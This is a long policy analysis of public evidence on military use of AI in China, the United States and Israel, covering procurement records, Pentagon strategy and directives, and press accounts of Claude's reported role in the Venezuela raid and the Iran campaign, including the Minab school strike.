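Patents and papers can reveal experiments that involved no purchase. In June 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described adapting Llama, Meta's free model, for intelligence work with public sources. Haver (2025) discusses this paper in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for Recorded Future, a company that sells security intelligence. Haver also found patent applications for systems that write intelligence reports, process satellite images and extract events from text. In one application, a state-owned defence institute proposed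 training a military language model on data from human spies, intercepted signals and other secret sources.

Haver grades her conclusions by how likely they are, and some rest on little evidence. She judges that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence because a defence contractor claimed to have supplied it with a DeepSeek-based tool. The claim may be true, but she warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work. Public bids can also be dishonest. 100 Trust has reportedly received a one-year ban from military procurement for submitting false documents with a bid.

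Academic claims need the same caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same work. The implied speedup of exactly 3,600 times looks more like a promotional figure than a measured one, and Reuters could not verify the claim.

Chinese military papers are more believable when they report problems, because researchers have less reason to invent them. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones. The more compact V3 sometimes produced unstable or risky tactical advice, including overly aggressive target choices. Defence institutes have also reported uneven response times and small test samples in their evaluations. These reports suggest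 that researchers have at least tried the models, which a tender alone would not show.

Patents also give some idea of the hardware. Over two years, Reuters found 35 applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips, from a PLA university and seven civilian universities with close defence ties. The United States banned sales of the A100 to China in 2022, but some of the chips could have arrived before the ban, since the documents don't give arrival dates. The applications also don't show whether anyone built the products they describe.

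*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems. The American companies may have logged these requests without any sign that the customer was military, in which case their usage studies could have counted the requests as civilian.

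### From request to working system

Probasco and colleagues say the requests they studied don't show whether anyone delivered a workable system or whether the PLA adopted it. In November 2024 the PLA asked for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, and a year later Reuters could not find out whether it had received any.

Dividing CSET's 2,857 awards by its 9,000 requests doesn't give the share of requests that led to a contract, because one purchase can produce several notices before the award and some awards may never appear in public. Finding that share would require matching each request to its outcome.

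The notices also exclude classified purchases. McFaul and colleagues describe how a company that does well in a public tender can later win contracts by private invitation. If this happens often, the public record is least complete for successful projects. A successful prototype might leave the same public tender and award notice as a failed one, because its later contracts are not made public.

Outsiders may also lose access to records they can now see. The 9,000 requests are no longer accessible online and the documents are sensitive, so Probasco and colleagues quote from them without citing individual notices, and invite readers with questions to contact them. Readers can check a percentage when the report prints both totals, but they can't easily check a translation or see how the researchers chose their examples. The new login on the US purchasing database is a small inconvenience by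 comparison. It helps that at least two research groups and a news agency have looked at PLA notices, and that their findings on DeepSeek broadly agree.

Some of these researchers also advocate for American policies. McFaul and Bresnick, for example, argue for restricting China's access to AI chips, and they published their preview two days before a House committee was due to discuss bills that would do so. They report that a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models, and that there were hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. This is good evidence that parts of the PLA want American chips. But sixteen chips are enough only to run and adapt those models, and far too few to train a frontier model. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use, and they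 note that many notices require Chinese technology.

Their more important argument is that the PLA uses models from China's commercial laboratories, so slowing those laboratories down would indirectly slow the PLA. That depends on how much military users need the newest model. If an older one is good enough for translating documents or drafting reports, restrictions on future chips won't stop them from using it. Nvidia says the Chinese military has all the domestic chips it needs, but it has an interest in saying so because it wants to keep selling to China.

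### Whether outsiders see more of Chinese buying than of American

Chinese procurement notices probably reveal more about stated intent than Pentagon announcements do. The Pentagon's announcement of its OpenAI agreement mentioned "warfighting and enterprise domains", while a PLA unit might list the languages, data sources and error rates it requires. The Pentagon also publishes requests for bids, so a fair comparison would use those instead, which none of these studies does. The Chinese notices have less of an advantage at the purchase stage and none after that.

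| Stage | Main public evidence for China | Main public evidence for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | Detailed requests, some naming a model | Speeches, budget requests, contract announcements |
| Purchase | Award notices, most with a price | Spending databases, some contract texts |
| Access | Suppliers' claims | Portal launches, court filings |
| Routine use | Occasional remarks by engineers | User counts, officials' comments |
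| Reliance in operations | Almost nothing | Officials' statements, litigation |
| Effect | Unverified claims in papers | Press reports, the military's own examples |

China has no public equivalent of GenAI.mil's user count or Anthropic's sworn testimony about Claude Gov. The nearest thing to evidence of routine use is a senior engineer's remark that his team at a state aircraft design institute was using DeepSeek. He works for a defence company, so his remark isn't evidence of use by a PLA unit.

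The Chinese notices can also give early warning, but the published studies have mostly been too slow to provide it. CSET's report on requests came out in February 2026 and covered notices from 2023 and 2024, so the newest were over a year old. A system requested in December 2024 with a six-month deadline would have been due by about the middle of 2025. Cheung and Lau used notices from roughly the previous six months, but a contractor could finish many of these projects even in that time.

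## What strategies, directives and doctrine show

A PLA tender concerns one system for one unit, but armed forces also publish documents about AI that apply to a whole ministry or service. People often quote these documents as evidence that an army is already using AI. The strength of that evidence depends on the type of document.

A *strategy* sets out non-binding aims. A *directive* contains orders that staff in an organisation must follow unless someone grants a waiver. *Doctrine* describes how forces should fight. It is usually based on what units have already tried, so a manual telling staff officers to check a model's summary against the original reports would be fairly good evidence that such summaries are in routine use. In a *budget justification*, a ministry explains to the legislature why it wants money, which the legislature can refuse. These categories overlap in practice, and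 the main American strategy contains many orders.

### The "AI-first" strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* on 9 January 2026. The six-page memorandum lists seven projects meant to turn the department into an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026).

Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it), and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. The two intelligence projects are Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn technical intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant, which relates in some way to deterrence. Project Grant's description,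 "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", is too vague to show what it does. The other two projects are GenAI.mil and a scheme for office agents.

Hegseth attached dates to several of his orders, which makes them easier to check than most strategies, but the results go mainly to other officials.

| Order | Due | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Each service, combatant command and agency picks at least three AI projects of its own | 8 February 2026 | The Chief Digital and AI Office, which ranks them |
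| Benchmarks for how objectively models answer | 9 April 2026 | Not stated |
| "Any lawful use" wording in contracts for AI services | 8 July 2026 | Suppliers, through their contracts |
| First demonstrations of the seven projects | 9 July 2026 | The Deputy Secretary and the technology chief, in monthly reports |
| Progress on the services' plans for fighting with AI | Every quarter | Hegseth |
| Measures of how much staff use AI and how it affects missions | No date | Officials who decide on funding |

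The measures in the last row are almost exactly what outsiders lack. If the Chief Digital and AI Office created them, the Pentagon now has figures on routine use and perhaps on effect, but Hegseth didn't order anyone to publish them.

Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials may therefore waive a public rule for a particular project while it formally remains in force, and outsiders would have no obvious way to find out. Congress's requirements are harder to avoid. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper by Courtney, compares Hegseth's demand for wartime speed with the binding provisions of that year's defence authorisation act.

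The individual services have written their own strategies. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites the Pentagon's strategy as one of its authorities, and Air Force Secretary Troy Meink writes in the document that carrying it out is "not optional". If later strategies repeat the aims of the first, they add little evidence of adoption.

Budget justifications can show whether a ministry is asking for money to pursue its stated aims, but they may not show all the funding for the first year of Hegseth's AI acceleration. He planned to pay for it partly with funds from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, and partly from a reserve that the department withholds from its budget. Money from either source need not appear under an AI heading in the ordinary yearly request. Later requests may be more informative, because Hegseth wants to base future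 funding decisions mainly on the usage and mission measures. An unexplained cut to one tool could then suggest that few people used it, though the cut would appear a year or more late and could have other causes.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With some exceptions, senior officials must review such a weapon before development begins and again before forces receive it.

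The Pentagon has published the review procedure but not its results. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that after the 2023 revision, reporters repeatedly asked the Pentagon whether any weapon had gone through the review and got no answer. Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary, acknowledged that the military had used autonomous weapon systems for decades, including the Phalanx guns that defend ships. Three years later the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). There may have been no reviews, either because nobody proposed a weapon that needed one or because every proposal fell under an exception.

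On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that this left time for proper analysis and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that adversaries might trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. No new version appears to have become public by early December. Officials may have missed the deadline, or finished the update and kept it private.

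Trump also ordered an annual review of the directive. This puts it on a fixed cycle for the first time, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out. If the Pentagon published each version, outsiders could compare them and see which restrictions it had loosened.

Outsiders would still learn little about frontier models, which mostly help people choose targets and don't fire weapons. If Claude, inside Maven, suggests a building to attack, an officer approves it and a pilot bombs it, no weapon has selected its own target, so the autonomous-weapon review doesn't apply. Hegseth could truthfully tell senators, as he did in April, that "humans make decisions", even if the officer approved every suggestion within seconds. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,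 prefers to update the existing definitions. A definition that covered the kill chain would bring software such as Maven into the review, which might affect what outsiders eventually see.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons. It sets out procedures but does not list the systems that have passed through them.

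### An inventory duty that lasted nineteen months

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. Its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), covered AI in national security systems, which the civilian inventory leaves out. The framework applied to the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense.

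Each agency had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly list of its high-impact AI uses, with the purpose, benefits and risks of each. The public would not have seen that list. But the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence each had to publish a yearly count of waivers from the framework's safety practices and say how many were still active. Agencies also had to publish any unclassified categories of use that they added to the framework's lists of prohibited and high-impact AI. Their oversight officials had to write a yearly report and release as much of it as secrecy allowed.

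The inventory would have been a weak measure of adoption. A use was "high-impact", roughly, if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks. This test was much like the civilian one that Wirtschafter criticised as too narrow. For intelligence reports, the framework presumed a high impact only when AI was the "sole means" of producing and disseminating the finished analysis. The inventory would therefore probably have left out cases where an analyst edited a draft written by a model, which is likely to be a far more common way to work.

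In the memorandum, the White House (2024) also expected many jobs then done by specialised tools to move to "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability". That would make any list of uses harder to keep, because when thousands of people use one model for whatever they need, it is hard to tell where one use ends and the next begins.

The agencies had 180 days to begin following the safety practices. Around the end of 2024, the Department of Defense (2024) was still developing its guidance on how to do so.

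These duties are almost certainly no longer in force. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but the framework was written to fulfil a section of NSM-25, and it is hard to see what else the phrase would cover. Individual agencies may have kept their own lists under internal policies, which Trump told them to revise only after new guidance arrives.

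Trump told the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB to write a policy for AI in national security systems by 3 September. It had to include "reporting requirements" and stay close to the civilian rules where appropriate. If they followed these instructions literally, the intelligence agencies could report more uses of AI than they did under Biden. But the White House didn't specify who would receive the reports or require the policy itself to be public. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

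### What agencies' own rules reveal

US intelligence agencies have published relatively little binding policy on AI. Their AI ethics framework, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in 2020, is a guide to help staff ask sensible questions about a system. The Biden White House only "encouraged" agencies to draw on it.

The Department of Homeland Security publishes a directive on AI that covers its intelligence offices and national security systems. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revision effective in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The officer must coordinate with other officials and document the reasons for a waiver, and can't override the law or government-wide policy.

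Biden's framework also permitted waivers, but only from its safety practices and for a year at a time, and the national security adviser had to be told of each one within three days. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said of the Department of Homeland Security's new waiver clause, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He noted that the department need not tell Congress or the public when it grants a waiver. The department's list of prohibited uses used to be decent evidence of what it was not doing with AI, at least officially, but the new clause makes the list much less informative.

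Routine technical rules can be better evidence of use than high-level ones. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction requires a person to review any AI-generated change to code that affects safety or security. It also bars developers from putting non-public information into a chatbot unless the chatbot runs on the department's systems and has approval. Officials rarely write rules this specific about something nobody does, so AI-assisted programming is probably already common in the department.

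The instruction also requires teams to record which models and versions they used to write or test software. If teams comply, officials could look up which software Claude had helped to write, even where the finished system doesn't contain Claude. Outsiders couldn't look this up, because the records go into each project's security file.

### Chinese journals and American complaints

Much of the Chinese military writing that outsiders can read is closer to the debates that precede doctrine than to doctrine itself. CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare. China's leaders expect AI to play a central role in future wars, but the defence experts writing in these journals were less confident. They described technical obstacles, such as poor data and inadequate testing, that could keep the PLA from benefiting much from AI. The review dates from 2024, so it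 is a better guide to long-standing weaknesses than to what units have done with DeepSeek since.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the United States had "little ability" to use the most powerful models for a broad range of important defence needs. They blamed a shortage of computing power and slow policy and procurement. By contrast, they thought Chinese AI companies and the PLA were already tightly integrated.

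Both groups are more credible about their own side, which they can see, than about the other. Even then, they may be complaining about obstacles partly to get more money. Generous and colleagues recommend a large new research effort and steps to adapt the national laboratories, one of which employs them. Still, their account fits what was known at the time. In November 2025 Claude was available on classified networks, but by Michael's account it was the only model the Pentagon relied on, and access to one model is far from broad use.

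They also warn that a lack of public breakthroughs is not reassuring, since any country would try to hide a discovery that gave it a strategic advantage. That is fair, but it doesn't justify assuming that such discoveries exist.

### Checking the documents against events

One of Hegseth's goals was to have "any lawful use" language in AI contracts by 8 July 2026, and it was at least partly met early. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced that its suppliers for classified networks had agreed to "lawful operational use". That wording is slightly different, and the announcement doesn't show that every Pentagon AI contract has such a clause. The goal also concerns only contract terms, so the Pentagon could meet it without any soldier using AI.

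The rule on new models has gone less well. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. He set no date for this to start, so strictly speaking no deadline has been missed. But ChatGPT took months to clear security testing for GenAI.mil, though a first delivery may well take longer than later updates. In June, five months after Hegseth's order, the White House was still telling agencies to catch up with the models the public could already use. The government more clearly dropped its promise of a yearly waiver count, whose legal basis disappeared along with NSM-25.

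The public plans omitted one of the most consequential known uses of military AI. During the war in Iran, the military used Maven and Claude to sift classified data and suggest hundreds of targets with precise locations, according to Washington Post reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). Hegseth's public strategy mentions neither Maven nor Claude. Its description of Agent Network comes close to describing this use, but a reader in January would have thought Agent Network was an experiment that was about to begin. Press reports say Claude was also used in the operation against Maduro, six days before Hegseth signed the strategy.

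The military may have described this work in a classified annex. The January strategy has one, and Hegseth refers to "special initiatives" in others. Trump's June memorandum ordered another. Counting only the seven public projects will therefore underestimate what the Pentagon is doing.

Ambitious statements can make adoption look wider than it is if readers take them as descriptions of current use. Hegseth described GenAI.mil as putting leading models in the hands of three million people "at all classification levels". By early May, about 1.3 million people had used the portal, which was for unclassified work.

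These two errors affect different kinds of use, so they don't cancel out. Officials have good reason to publicize office tools, which are safe to discuss and make the department look modern. They say least about intelligence and targeting. Someone who relies on strategies will probably overestimate how many clerks use AI and underestimate how many targeting officers do.

The orders that follow a strategy are often more useful than the strategy itself, if they become public. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum that set out a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command is only a concept for now and that some of the budget powers he described may need legislation. Within a day of the signing, the Army issued guidance naming the kinds of autonomous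 equipment it wanted to field faster by fiscal 2028. Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines in an internal memo, which became public through Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

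## What leaks, press reports and officials' accounts say about actual use

Plans and purchasing records rarely show what a headquarters did with a model. Outsiders usually learn this only when someone talks, anonymously to a reporter or openly at a conference. These accounts are almost the only evidence of how AI is routinely used, how much people rely on it and what effect it has, and they are hard to check. It is still unclear from them what AI contributed to an American strike on a school in Iran, the most serious incident so far.

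### Claude in the Venezuela operation

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. On 13 February, 41 days later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation and had got it through Palantir. Reuters wrote that it could not immediately verify the account and that the Pentagon, the White House, Anthropic and Palantir had not answered its questions (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

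Anthropic then told Fox News, in a statement also carried by the radio station WFMD, that it could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude "for any specific operation, classified or otherwise", and that any use had to comply with its policies. The statement neither confirms nor rules out that Claude helped plan the raid.

Many outlets repeated the story within a day or two, but most were relaying one newspaper's anonymous sources, so it looked better corroborated than it was. Some details also changed. Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro* repeated the claim that Anthropic was the first AI developer whose model the Pentagon had used in classified operations. The Guardian's version, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*, calls it the first *known* one, a safer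 claim because outsiders can't rule out earlier undisclosed use.

The Guardian also said it was unclear how the military had used Claude, which it described as able to do anything from processing PDFs to piloting autonomous drones. Summarising documents about Maduro's guards would be a very different use from directing aircraft over Caracas. The report is therefore some evidence that Claude was used in an operation, but it doesn't show whether the operation depended on Claude.

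The aftermath of the raid may be better evidence. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) repeats an allegation that an Anthropic employee asked someone at Palantir how Claude had been used in the raid. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) summarises an Axios account in which Anthropic went further and raised concerns. This is probably the incident that the Pentagon later used against the company in court, although the California ruling doesn't name the operation. If the employee did ask, somebody at Anthropic thought Claude had been involved but didn't know how.

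### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and the next report about Claude appeared only about a day later. The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic’s Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026), published on 1 March, relays the Journal's account. Anonymous sources said that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and other military headquarters around the world were using Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification, and battle scenario simulations". The command declined to comment on specific systems. Axios separately reported Claude's use in the attack, according to Newser's *Pentagon Got Help From Claude in Iran* (2026).

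The Algemeiner presents the list of tasks as what headquarters generally do with Claude. By 4 March, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) reported that Central Command had used Claude for the same tasks during the strikes. Both accounts may be true, but only the second is about the attack.

The Washington Post soon cited three people familiar with Maven who said it was helping to find and rank targets in real time, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which reprints the Post's findings. Two of them said that most parts of the military now used Claude with Maven every day. This is the most direct public claim of routine use on classified networks, though "most parts" could mean many users in each command or only a handful. The Pentagon did not answer questions about Maven's role, and Anthropic and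 Palantir declined to comment, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*.

Within a week of the first strikes, Central Command confirmed to Bloomberg that it was using AI of some kind (*US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). On 11 March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, spoke in a video of "a variety of advanced AI tools". A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven now let commanders pick a target, choose a way to attack it and order the strike in one system instead of eight or nine. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) quotes both men, and neither mentions Claude in the quoted remarks. Official confirmation that Claude had been used in Maven came indirectly, when Emil Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to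 other models.

Accounts of Claude's role there vary a good deal. Klare writes that the combined system can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that helped Maven's other parts work together and gave operators a simpler interface, but did not itself recommend targets. Much of Maven, including its damage assessment, predates large language models. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify "points of interest". Albergotti writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that Claude scans and summarises documents.

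Some of this disagreement may be about wording. Suppose an officer types a request for every missile battery near a port, and Claude turns it into a database search. One writer could fairly say that Claude produced a list of targets, and another could fairly say that it fetched a list analysts had already made.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the harder-to-defend claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but the Post reported that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds. Someone probably merged the two figures.

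The effect of all this on the campaign is even harder to establish. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the 1,000 strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Cooper said the assault was nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, when Maven didn't exist. So the tenfold increase is unlikely to be in the number of strikes, though it might be in the number of targets a staff of a given size can process.

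The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and preparation. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the first day was roughly three times as busy as the average. Albergotti's sources say Central Command keeps a list of targets that the US has built up over decades. Many of the first day's targets may have come from that list, in which case the high count reflects long preparation as well as the speed of the software.

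### The school in Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guards naval base next door. The Times found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two by 2016, and that the school had its own entrances and a painted sports field.

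AI could have affected the strike at several points. Defense One, drawing on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes how targeting usually works. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places forces must not hit, such as schools. A weapons specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the likely consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff send orders to the units. Maven can speed up some of these steps, but if the database labels a school as a military building, the people and software at later steps will start from that error.

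The first detailed findings came 11 days after the strike. People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told the Times that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators had considered whether an AI model was to blame, but officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected human error. The next day, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported.

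Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, also blamed humans. They said AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because a simple internet search could have turned up the school. Klare wrote in May that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had been on "an AI-generated target list". The Times's account of the preliminary findings mentions no such list, and Klare himself calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

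In June Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). He also said the use had not broken Anthropic's rules, because "a human made that final call, not Claude" (quoted by Amnesty International USA). If Anthropic didn't know exactly how its models were used, he can't have learned this from its records. He was presumably relying on what the Pentagon says about its procedures.

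The accounts changed in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the internal inquiry. The officials said heavy dependence on AI had contributed to the strike, along with bad intelligence and old imagery. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target.

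Bloomberg also reported that Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The military's specialists in civilian harm had not assessed it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* explains that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but had recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes the missed note.

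The two main versions can be reconciled. The error probably began with people who did not update a database, as officials said in March. Staff under pressure to approve many targets quickly may then have assumed that Maven would catch such errors, which it evidently didn't. The September version deserves more weight because its sources had taken part in the inquiry and had six more months of evidence. But they too were anonymous, and they were describing a report that outsiders cannot read.

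None of this reporting separates any contribution by Claude from those of the many other programs that Maven combines, and a recommendation from Maven may not have involved a language model at all. No public evidence shows whether Claude had any part in the strike on the school.

The Pentagon could probably clear up some of this by releasing its report on the Iran school strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report about one delay. By October the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, and senior officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report doesn't appear to have come out since. A Senate committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel money until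 he releases it. The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a House committee within 30 days of completing it, though that wouldn't necessarily make it public.

The unproven version has entered at least one public dataset. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a software-written entry in the organisation's incidents monitor, states that an AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error. The monitor's explanation of its classification instead discusses Anthropic's contract dispute and concludes that no direct harm occurred. A researcher who counted such entries would record Claude as the reported cause of more than 150 deaths, although the evidence doesn't support that claim.

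### Israel

According to Defense One, the tendency to find targets faster than anyone can verify them is even stronger in Israel's armed forces. The best-known evidence comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. In November 2023 they described The Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. In April 2024 they described Lavender, which marks individuals as suspected militants.

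Six Israeli intelligence officers told the two outlets that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools that helped analysts cross-check intelligence. Neither Lavender nor The Gospel is a frontier model. But a figure such as 20 seconds per target, if accurate, is better evidence of how much officers rely on a system than any count of users, and nothing comparable is public about Claude's use in Iran.

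A February 2025 Associated Press investigation covered the Israeli military's use of frontier models. It drew on internal company data and found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Outsiders rarely obtain a vendor's usage figures for an army at war. But the starting level may have been very low, and the total doesn't show how much of the use was for choosing targets and how much was for office work or translation.

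Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing a huge archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, saying its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

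Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. A company that hosts an army's work on its commercial cloud can therefore notice a good deal from bills and storage volumes, though Microsoft found the evidence only after journalists had told it where to look. Anthropic had no such visibility into the use of Claude Gov, according to its sworn testimony.

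### Intelligence agencies

Military use and intelligence use are hard to separate. Until this year Maven belonged to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. Defense One reported that Deputy Secretary Feinberg, in a letter of 9 March, ordered Maven's transfer to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office by 8 April. So when the war with Iran began, an intelligence agency was running the platform that military commanders used to find targets.

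In May 2024, AP reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-built chatbot that summarised public and commercially available information. This is one of the oldest accounts of routine use at the CIA and still the most specific, but it doesn't show what analysts did with secret material. The later reports about Anthropic's models at the CIA and the National Security Agency describe access more than use.

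Allied services have said even less. Sir Richard Moore, then head of Britain's MI6, said in 2023 that his staff used AI to support their own judgement, without naming a product. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was building its own language model, trained on intercepted Arabic conversations. When a service builds its own model, no vendor can later describe or restrict its use.

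There is almost no public information about the effects of using AI. Analysts' mistakes tend to stay in secret reports, and an outsider who learned that an assessment was wrong would still have to find out whether a model had helped write it.

### Officials on their own tools

Officials talk much more freely about GenAI.mil. Michael said in June 2026 that it had grown from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million. The portal opened that December, so the increase mostly reflects people getting access and trying it.

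Reporters also described the platform's users differently. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, calls the 1.5 million "daily users", which other accounts don't. A few weeks later, Kelley reported almost 1.7 million users in total. If 1.5 million people had been logging in every day, the portal would have had hardly any occasional users, which is implausible for a new office tool.

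The September figure is better because it covers a specific week. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a number equal to more than half of the department's roughly 3.5 million staff. The portal had only recently added ChatGPT and Grok, so some of those users may have come to look at the new models. A weekly count a year from now would be better evidence of habitual use.

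Much of the actual use is probably office work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT for documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling out travel forms. MeriTalk describes an Army chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, and an agent for the World Cup security team that cut the time for a report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These examples are believable because they are ordinary, though officials speaking at a conference are unlikely to describe their failures.

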